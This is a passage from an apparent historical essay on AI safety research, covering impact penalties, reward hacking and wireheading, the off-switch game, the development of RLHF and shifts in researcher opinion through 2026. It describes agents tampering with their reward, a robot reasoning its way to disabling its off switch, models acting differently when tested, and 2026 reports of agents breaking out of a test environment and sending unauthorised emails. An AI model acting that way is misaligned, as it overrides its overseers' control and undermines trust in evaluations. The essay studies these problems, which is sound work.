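The hard part is defining the penalty, *R*. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which nobody managed to turn it on. One of their measures uses a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty depends on how much the AI's existence changes the probabilities of different combinations of these facts. They hope that no AI could take over the world without affecting some of them.

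But even a harmless action can have large effects. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for a different candidate because of what he ate and so decides a close election. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it and many other small events might have changed the result.

Amodei and colleagues turned the idea into an "impact regularizer". A regularizer is a penalty that machine learning researchers add to an objective to discourage an unwanted property, so their readers already knew how to use one. They pointed out that an agent penalised for any change from the starting state would try to stop other people from changing things too. It is better to penalise differences from what would happen if the agent did nothing, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent is carrying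 something heavy. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this difficulty by assuming that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, which makes the starting state and the result of doing nothing the same.

They also suggested having an agent learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This was a contribution from machine learning, but seven years later, *Low impact agency* (2023) concluded that researchers still had trouble even defining low impact.

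### Reward hacking and wireheading

Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a more general form of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Wireheading is named after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a button.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why something similar might happen in AI. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, and in a video game the most efficient way to get reward is to play well. But an agent that could alter its own hardware or software would get more by fixing its reward at the maximum. It would then stop pursuing its designers' goal and try only to protect its own existence. *AIXIjs* (2017), which demonstrates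 such agents in software, says that wireheading is almost by definition rational for a reward maximiser.

Both works trace the idea to Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives. Amodei and colleagues cite later work, including papers by Dewey and a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change what it perceives. Omohundro presented his paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and Ring and Orseau's appeared in the proceedings of a later one.

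This group is hard to assign to either tradition. Its members studied machines with general abilities, which wasn't the same as worrying about extinction but wasn't mainstream AI research either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says that serious researchers had avoided the subject for decades and left it mostly to "crackpots".

Other parts of the reward hacking problem have ordinary origins. Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" appeared in a management journal in 1975. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues apply it to a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes up with the amount of cleaning, and which then pours the bleach down the drain. They also cite work on online advertising,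 where a program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still. Another source they cite is experiments by Adrian Thompson in 1997 and by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which simulated evolution produced circuits that worked in unexpected ways.

The idea that people get what they reward is old and mainstream, but the idea of an agent that tampers with the reward itself came from theorists of general AI. Amodei and colleagues borrowed directly from those theorists when they proposed a more realistic delusion box as an experiment.

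### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward comes from a thorough inspection by a person, which takes too long to do every time. The robot could learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and later that visible dirt does too. It should also learn when these quicker signals stop being reliable, for instance when it has hidden the dirt under a rug.

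The account of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems* draws heavily on an essay from a series on "AI control" that Christiano had begun publishing online in 2015. The methods the paper proposes came mostly from established machine learning. One, in which a top-level agent gives tasks to others below it, goes back to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2014, Christian Daniel and colleagues studied how a robot could learn a reward from human feedback, which became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because Christiano belonged to both the existential risk and machine learning communities, scalable oversight is a poor test of which community identified the problems first.

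Safe exploration has a much clearer history. Amodei and colleagues cite surveys from 2014 and 2015, and a 2012 paper by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel on how a learning agent can avoid states it can't get back from. The motive was practical, to keep robots such as helicopters from crashing. Engineers could program a helicopter to climb whenever it got too near the ground, but this approach works only if they can list the possible disasters in advance.

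The problem of distributional shift came from statistics. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied how to correct a model when the inputs it will receive differ from those in its training data, by giving more weight to training examples that are typical of the new conditions. This works if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, which nobody can check without correct answers from the new conditions. Some of the agenda's authors had seen the problem in their own work, when speech recognition systems trained on clear recordings made mistakes on noisy ones with high confidence. They also recommended methods from econometrics that date back to 1949.

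The weapons machine that Norbert Wiener described in 1960 faced both problems, since it couldn't practise on real wars and military technology would change after its training. But Wiener isn't among the 170 references that Amodei and colleagues list, so there is no sign that they got either problem from him.

Shutdown wasn't one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper mentioned it briefly under side effects and called it interesting in its own right, citing an early version of the off-switch game, described below, and a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting agents while they learn. *Concrete Problems* cited neither Omohundro's paper nor *Corrigibility*.

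The table gives the earliest clear statement of each problem among the works that these papers cite or that this history has already mentioned. The first clear statement of the safe exploration problem is probably older than the one listed, since the surveys cover older research.

| Problem | AI, engineering and neighbouring fields | Existential risk researchers and theorists of general AI | Borrowing or resemblance |
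|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Weld and Etzioni (1994); related to the frame problem (1969) | Bostrom's calculating machine (2002); Armstrong (2012) as a problem in its own right | Borrowed from Armstrong; resembles Weld and Etzioni's work |
| Reward hacking | Kerr (1975) on people; Thompson (1997) on evolved circuits | Omohundro (2008); Ring and Orseau (2011) | Borrowed from both columns |
| Scalable oversight | Daniel and colleagues (2014) | Christiano (2015) | Problem borrowed from Christiano, methods from machine learning |
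| Safe exploration | Wiener (1960); Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) | None cited | Borrowed from reinforcement learning; resembles Wiener's example |
| Distributional shift | Wiener (1960); Shimodaira (2000) | Yudkowsky's "technical failure" (2008), in general terms only | Borrowed from statistics; resembles the other two |
| Shutdown | Turing (1951); Wiener (1960) | Omohundro (2008); Soares and colleagues (2015) | The off-switch game credits Turing, Omohundro and Soares |

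The problems on the agenda came from more than one group. Mainstream researchers already knew about the problems that arise while a system is learning, because those problems damaged their robots and made their predictions less accurate. Existential risk researchers and theorists of general AI contributed more to the problems in which a capable agent pursues the wrong objective or evades control by the people in charge of it.

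### The off-switch game

Researchers sometimes took a problem from one tradition and solved it, at least partly, with tools from the other. The clearest example is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The paper begins with Turing's remark about turning off the power and Omohundro's argument that an agent would try to prevent this. It describes its model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*.

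Their main tool, however, came from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method observes behaviour, such as an expert's driving, and infers the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Russell developed algorithms for it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about the danger from advanced AI. In 2016 the Berkeley group extended it to a cooperative version, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is.

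In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human knows the value and, if the robot waits, either allows the action or presses the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
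|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | 10, because the human allows it | 0, because the human presses the switch | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone and waiting for the human to decide. It does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the human's choice gives the robot free information. A standard result in decision theory is that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

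In *Corrigibility*, pressing the button changes which scoring rule the agent uses but gives it no information about what people want. Here the robot treats a press as evidence that the action was bad. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from a press and would have no positive reason to wait.

The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, regardless of the action's value, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2 once *e* is greater than 0.4, and the robot then does better by acting without asking. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it will act without asking if the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot waits only if the human's chance of error is smaller than the chance that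 the action is harmful.

Sometimes the robot would be right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But people most need the switch when a robot is confident and mistaken, and such a robot would decide not to wait by the same reasoning.

Making the robot less confident helps only up to a point. A robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable its off switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

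*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) made the model more precise by restating it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance first picks the action's value. A 2017 paper by Carey, cited in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, found that a robot may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Soares and colleagues had raised much the same worry in 2015. Designers using the Berkeley group's approach therefore have to specify the right uncertainty about the goal rather than the goal itself, which may be easier, but they can still get it wrong.

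### Agendas that did not mention extinction

A research agenda's omission of existential risk is poor evidence of who wrote it or why. Critch and Krueger compared five technical agendas and remarked that none discussed existential risk at length, which could suggest that mainstream researchers had taken the problems and dropped the reason for studying them. But two of the five agendas came from MIRI. Even *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote there in 2014, did not directly discuss existential risk, although it warned of "catastrophic damage".

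Critch and Krueger offered a simpler explanation. Most work that might help prevent extinction also applies to smaller problems, and researchers naturally explain it with the smaller problems because those are more concrete. They called this overlap "a feature, not a bug", since it helps people with different concerns work together. They also agreed with Amodei and colleagues that a useful discussion of accidents doesn't need extreme scenarios.

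They were more worried that a method might work on present systems, give people a false sense of security, and then fail on powerful ones. For example, a command to stop and power down works on a simple program, but not on one that can copy itself to another machine first. An experiment with vases would not reveal this. Researchers have to start with the systems they have, but someone still has to ask which results will carry over to powerful ones, and an agenda that never mentions powerful systems gives its readers little reason to ask.

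### Four real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a different criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They looked for real cases that matched three of the five problems and found that the categories missed much of what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes because companies improve self-driving cars by collecting data on public roads. In the 2018 Uber crash, the person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on their drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Its driver could have taken over at any moment but had come to rely too much on the system.

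Their example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on the adviser over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and published studies, and no physician trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

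Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should pay more attention to engineering practice, to real cases, and to the people a system affects, including those its designers never consulted. Their conclusion is close to Nancy Leveson's system safety approach.

Some of the poor fit comes from the choice of cases. The harm in the Netflix case came from the company's decision to release the data, not from a system that behaved in a way its designers didn't intend. Watson's trouble looks a lot like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not test. They describe a drug that was approved after trials on 55 patients and changed the guidelines for treating lung cancer. Only four of those patients had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's recommendations. They also present the project's closure as a result of this, although the drug dates from 2018 and the article they cite on the closure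 dates from 2017.

Amodei and colleagues had also said that their methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. They were choosing problems for machine learning researchers to work on, and management failures, such as not checking on drivers, fall outside that field.

The Tesla crash is harder to dismiss. The car had a working override and the driver had every reason to use it, but didn't realise anything was wrong until it was too late. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the human always knows the value of the machine's action. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people need information as well as a switch to stop a machine. None of the five problems is about keeping a person ready to intervene.

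## Why mainstream interest grew after 2017

In 2016 most AI researchers worked on other things and were content to leave worrying about advanced AI to a few colleagues. By the end of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. People usually attribute the change to the existential risk researchers' arguments, the behaviour of language models, or commerce.

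### Three explanations

One view is that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell gradually persuaded people through their arguments, with help from workshops, grants and career advice. A second is that researchers took the danger seriously only when they saw what language models could do, especially GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022. A third is that companies can't sell a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers, so they pay people to fix these problems, whether or not those people worry about extinction.

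| Explanation | When interest should grow | Who should join | What they should work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and field-building | Before capable systems exist | People who know the older arguments and cite them | Problems that future systems might have |
| Behaviour of language models | Suddenly, after 2020 and 2022 | People with no earlier tie to existential risk research | Abilities and failures they have seen |
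| Commerce | As products come to market | Company engineers and others who build on their methods | Whatever makes products usable |

These explanations can all be partly true, and one cause can lead to another. For example, an argument might persuade only a handful of people, who then invent something that sells. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test because each explanation partly fits it. People who worried about superintelligence developed it, it corrects misbehaviour in language models, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

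### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. In its original form it has five steps:

1. An agent acts in some environment, such as a video game.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices.
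4. The agent learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.
5. The person compares clips of the improved agent, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. If clip A has a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

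e*ᵃ* / (e*ᵃ* + e*ᵇ*)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this gives about 73 per cent. If the person picks B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. After hundreds of choices, the scores roughly reflect what the person wants.

### The 2017 experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They hid the real score from the agent, so it could learn what to do only from people's choices. Most of these people were contractors, who read a sentence or two about the task and then compared clips lasting one or two seconds.

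| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned a good deal on most; did better than training on the real score in a driving game; never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |

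The backflip is the most interesting result because it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward for one by hand. The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues also found a failure of the kind that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called reward hacking. In one set of tests, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher real score. When it compared clips only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the real score, and the agent maximised that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent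 learns.

The paper gives two reasons for its research. One is practical, since reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear score, and many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg, don't have one. The other is the concern that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values, for which the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an article by Russell, and *Concrete Problems*. It describes telling agents our real objectives as "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

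The six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several had earlier ties to the subject. They included Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and Jan Leike. Leike's thesis had discussed agents that tamper with their own reward. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) introduces Paul Christiano, another of the authors, as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains that he saw the method as a first step towards harder ones, for systems whose actions people can't easily judge. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. This is his own recollection, but it fits the paper's emphasis on minimising human time.

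The work began three years before GPT-3, and the people behind it knew the older arguments and cited them. All this would be expected if those arguments led to the growth in mainstream interest.

### Earlier work with other motives

The idea of learning from human judgements was older and did not depend on concern about extinction. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the use of human advice in training back to a program from the 1990s. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a paper on TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it among the first papers to resemble the modern method. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human feedback to train the controller of an artificial limb.

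Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as papers from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that they collected feedback much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues had proposed in 2012. They described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep learning on much more complex behaviour.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues on whether learned reward models could keep more capable systems aligned. It traces the method's older roots to control theory, experiments on animal behaviour and a 1662 logic textbook that weighed goods and evils by their probability. Alignment researchers brought techniques from this older research to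 language models.

### From robots to ChatGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Contractors chose the best of four continuations of a text. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote in a requested style well enough that people preferred its text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

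A language model that only tried to please the reward model might drift into nonsense that happened to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

where *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the new model gives to a text, and *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives to it. The number *β* sets the size of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1, a text that has become ten times as likely as before loses about 0.23 points, while one that is just as likely as before loses nothing.

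Ziegler and colleagues credit this idea to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue, though it looks a lot like Stuart Armstrong's formula for a low-impact AI, which also subtracts a weighted penalty for departing from a baseline.

Summaries were harder, and after training on 60,000 choices by contractors, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The contractors liked the results, perhaps because they used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The model may therefore have learned to satisfy that shortcut, which would be a serious weakness in a method meant for systems that people can't easily check.

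Its successor, InstructGPT, was a commercial product. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a user asks. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it responded with two more requests for stories. They called GPT-3's objective "misaligned", and the error is essentially the same as the one in Wiener's bottle factory.

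They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model).
2. Contractors ranked the model's responses to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model learned to get high scores from the reward model on 31,000 prompts.

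Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85 per cent of the time. When a response was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

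InstructGPT wrote about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better without that request and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It also showed no general improvement on bias. Following instructions better makes a model less likely to cause accidents but also easier to misuse.

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research. They described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, and cited Bostrom when they acknowledged that their work didn't address the problems that only such systems would raise. They also made a commercial argument. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3, and they argued that improving alignment was more cost-effective than building a larger model, at least for their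 customers' tasks.

The commercial and safety motives were connected. Ouyang and colleagues worried that companies might not adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", the performance lost by making a system safer. They therefore saw commercial success as part of what would make an alignment method work.

### Would it have happened anyway?

OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it in its chatbot, Claude. Some people who worried about existential risk thought this had increased the danger, because it turned language models into a profitable product and drew investment into more powerful ones. Christiano replied in his 2023 essay that RLHF had added little to profits so far, since training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10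 billion of investment into AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT's convenient chat window explained more of its success than RLHF did.

The InstructGPT results are some evidence against Christiano's view, because contractors preferred responses from the full method to those from imitation alone about 73 per cent of the time. But these preferences don't show how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot.

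He also expected that others would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and there is good evidence for that. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on summaries, Florian Böhm and colleagues were independently training a summariser on a reward learned from human evaluations. But OpenAI adopted RLHF early and on a large scale, through a small group of researchers. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Christiano and John Schulman co-wrote the 2022 paper. All three had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

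Arguments about risks from advanced AI explain well who developed RLHF and when, but commerce better explains its spread. By 2023 an engineer who had never heard of Bostrom could work full time on a method from alignment research because it made a chatbot more helpful. Research on RLHF is therefore poor evidence that the people doing it are concerned about advanced AI. Christiano himself rejected the "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and wanted researchers to show that their work addressed real failures.

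### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Commerce does little to explain the two most famous changes of mind. Hinton resigned from Google in spring 2023 so he could speak about the danger. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

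Hinton's new reason was that many copies of one model can learn separately and share the results instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. He thought this was how chatbots could know so much more than any person. The argument concerns how capable machines might become, and doesn't show that they would be hard to control. Hinton was also concerned about misuse, and another Fortune report (2023) quotes him as saying that it is hard to prevent "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

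TIME reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that his field's results had long seemed too far from human abilities for him to think much about their dangers. He now believed that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control. He also objected to a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and denied having said so.

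In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) mentions that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, and David Krueger remembers him accepting years earlier that a few people should work on it. He argues that AI might reach superhuman abilities within a few years, though it might take decades, and that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when the harm could be so large. Russell and colleagues had used much the same reasoning when they compared safety research to insurance.

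Bengio therefore doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. ChatGPT changed his estimate of how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and he understood from the older arguments why that mattered. The same is probably true of others. The most common objection from 2014 to 2016 was that the problem was too remote to work on. Someone who had rejected the arguments only for that reason had much less reason to do so after using ChatGPT.

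Both men were alarmed by how much the models could do, and neither gave an accident as his reason. The models' abilities seem to have persuaded them while the failures were still mostly false statements and offensive text.

### Letters, institutes and reports

In 2023, older organisations issued public letters that attracted new signatories. In March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but the leading laboratories did not stop.

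In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading companies.

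The 2015 open letter called for robust and beneficial AI, which sceptics could also support. The 2023 sentence mentioned extinction, so we can infer much more about what its signatories believed, though not whether they expected an accident or deliberate misuse. Company heads also had an interest in presenting their products as powerful, although warning that those products might kill everyone would be an unusual way to advertise them.

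The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the summit that Britain hosted. Christiano soon became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with him on the 2019 language model paper, led research at the British one. Both had been doing this work since before GPT-3, but governments wanted such experts only after ChatGPT. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The British government replaced it with "security", which suggests more interest in misuse.

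The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The News International's *Is AI heading into dangerous territory?* reports that 100 experts guided the 2026 edition and that 30 countries, including China and the United Kingdom, backed it, but that the American government declined to. Bengio said that some AI systems recognise when they are being tested and behave differently to satisfy the testers.

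This affects whether developers can tell if a system is concealing something, which was the central question in the dispute over Garfinkel's aeroplane windows. If Bengio is right, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The system doesn't necessarily have a hidden goal, since it may just have learned what earns approval in a setting that looks like a test.

### Accidents with AI agents in 2026

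By 2026, real accidents had happened. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that there were 700 agents and that they were trying to solve a problem. It adds that this is partly what people worried about AI catastrophe had long feared. There were smaller cases too. The News International reports that Anthropic's own risk assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 described the model sending unauthorised emails.

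The break-in resembles the 1994 example of a software agent that deletes irreplaceable files to free up disk space, because both agents do damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave them. The break-in is weaker support for Omohundro's claim that an AI would protect itself, because an agent can break into a computer to finish a task without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems that they couldn't fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Arab 48's *باحثون يحذرون من سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes filmed statements that the non-profit Palisade Research collected from current and former laboratory researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure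 of at least 10 per cent in one of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that several former colleagues had contacted him privately after the Hugging Face break-in to express similar fears.

Prominent AI researchers also published a paper that month urging policymakers to prepare for systems that can repeatedly improve themselves. I. J. Good had described that possibility in 1959, and the AAAI panel was sceptical of it fifty years later.

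Many of these people already worked on AI safety or policy, so their support is weak evidence that mainstream opinion had changed. Irving, who also made a statement, had worked in the field for years. Wider support came in November. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety also led a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the centre's own newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

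Commercial pressure both encouraged and discouraged caution. Customers don't want to buy an agent that might commit a crime while doing its job, so companies have a reason to study unauthorised behaviour. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI postponed a more powerful model in September, and that Amodei, now head of Anthropic, called for slower development, with Altman's support. But both companies kept releasing other models, and some of the filmed researchers said that laboratories tend to reward people who build more advanced systems more than people who urge caution. Anthropic, which had planned to warn investors that advanced AI might endanger humanity, sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion.

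Kokotajlo said some laboratory leaders believe that stopping on their own would make matters worse because their competitors would continue. Vinge had warned of the same competitive pressure in 1993. Irving disagreed with the leaders, arguing that a company can reduce the risks it creates without waiting for its competitors.

### Researchers who still disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his mind in 2023. He argues that language models learn mostly from text, understand the physical world poorly and can't plan well, so human-level AI will need a different design. He expects engineers to build limits into that design and gradually make it safer, as they did with jet engines. His argument is a reason to doubt that today's models will take over the world, but it is less reassuring about smaller accidents, because the agents that broke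 into Hugging Face did so without matching humans' general abilities.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, but he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He worries that people will rely on unreliable systems and that others will use them to spread falsehoods, both of which could happen without superintelligence.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks that people often discuss extinction without anything they can measure, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Her main example is the use of AI models to help operate nuclear systems, which she says could cause catastrophic failures. Engineers can study this danger with methods that nuclear safety specialists already use.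 Extinction has no record of past failures to learn from, so estimates of its probability rely much more on argument.

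## How much mainstream interest has grown

About half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in December 2024 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Yet only about 3 per cent of papers at the main AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 were primarily about AI safety. Concern about advanced AI seems to have spread much further through the mainstream than research on it has, though both figures depend a good deal on who or what was counted, and how.

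### Papers at the main conferences

Roytburg and Miller counted papers in order to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues, published from 2020 to 2025. Four venues cover AI in general, five cover language, and three specialise in ethics or safety.
2. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and kept the papers that matched at least one. Nearly 12,000 did.
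3. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of these papers and rejected those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442.
4. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety terms, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both.

This identified 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Pure safety papers were about 2.8 per cent of everything the venues published.

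| Venue | Papers collected | Kept as safety or ethics | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| Five language venues | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| AIES and FAccT (ethics) | 1,473 | 1,349 | 91.6% |
| SaTML (security and trustworthiness) | 130 | 112 | 86.2% |

Safety and ethics together made up about 5.9 per cent of papers at the four general conferences. Safety alone must have made up less, unless the method missed a lot of relevant work.

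The keyword search may have missed some safety papers. In a test, it found 91 per cent of known ones, but those came from the same literature surveys that had supplied the keywords, so it would probably do worse on research that uses different vocabulary. The language model did better. When two people checked 120 of its decisions, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

The filter's acceptance rate also differed between conferences. The language model accepted 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that had passed the keyword search, but only 1,038 of the 1,970 from NeurIPS. The reason is unclear, since the two conferences publish similar research. Their final shares are still fairly close.

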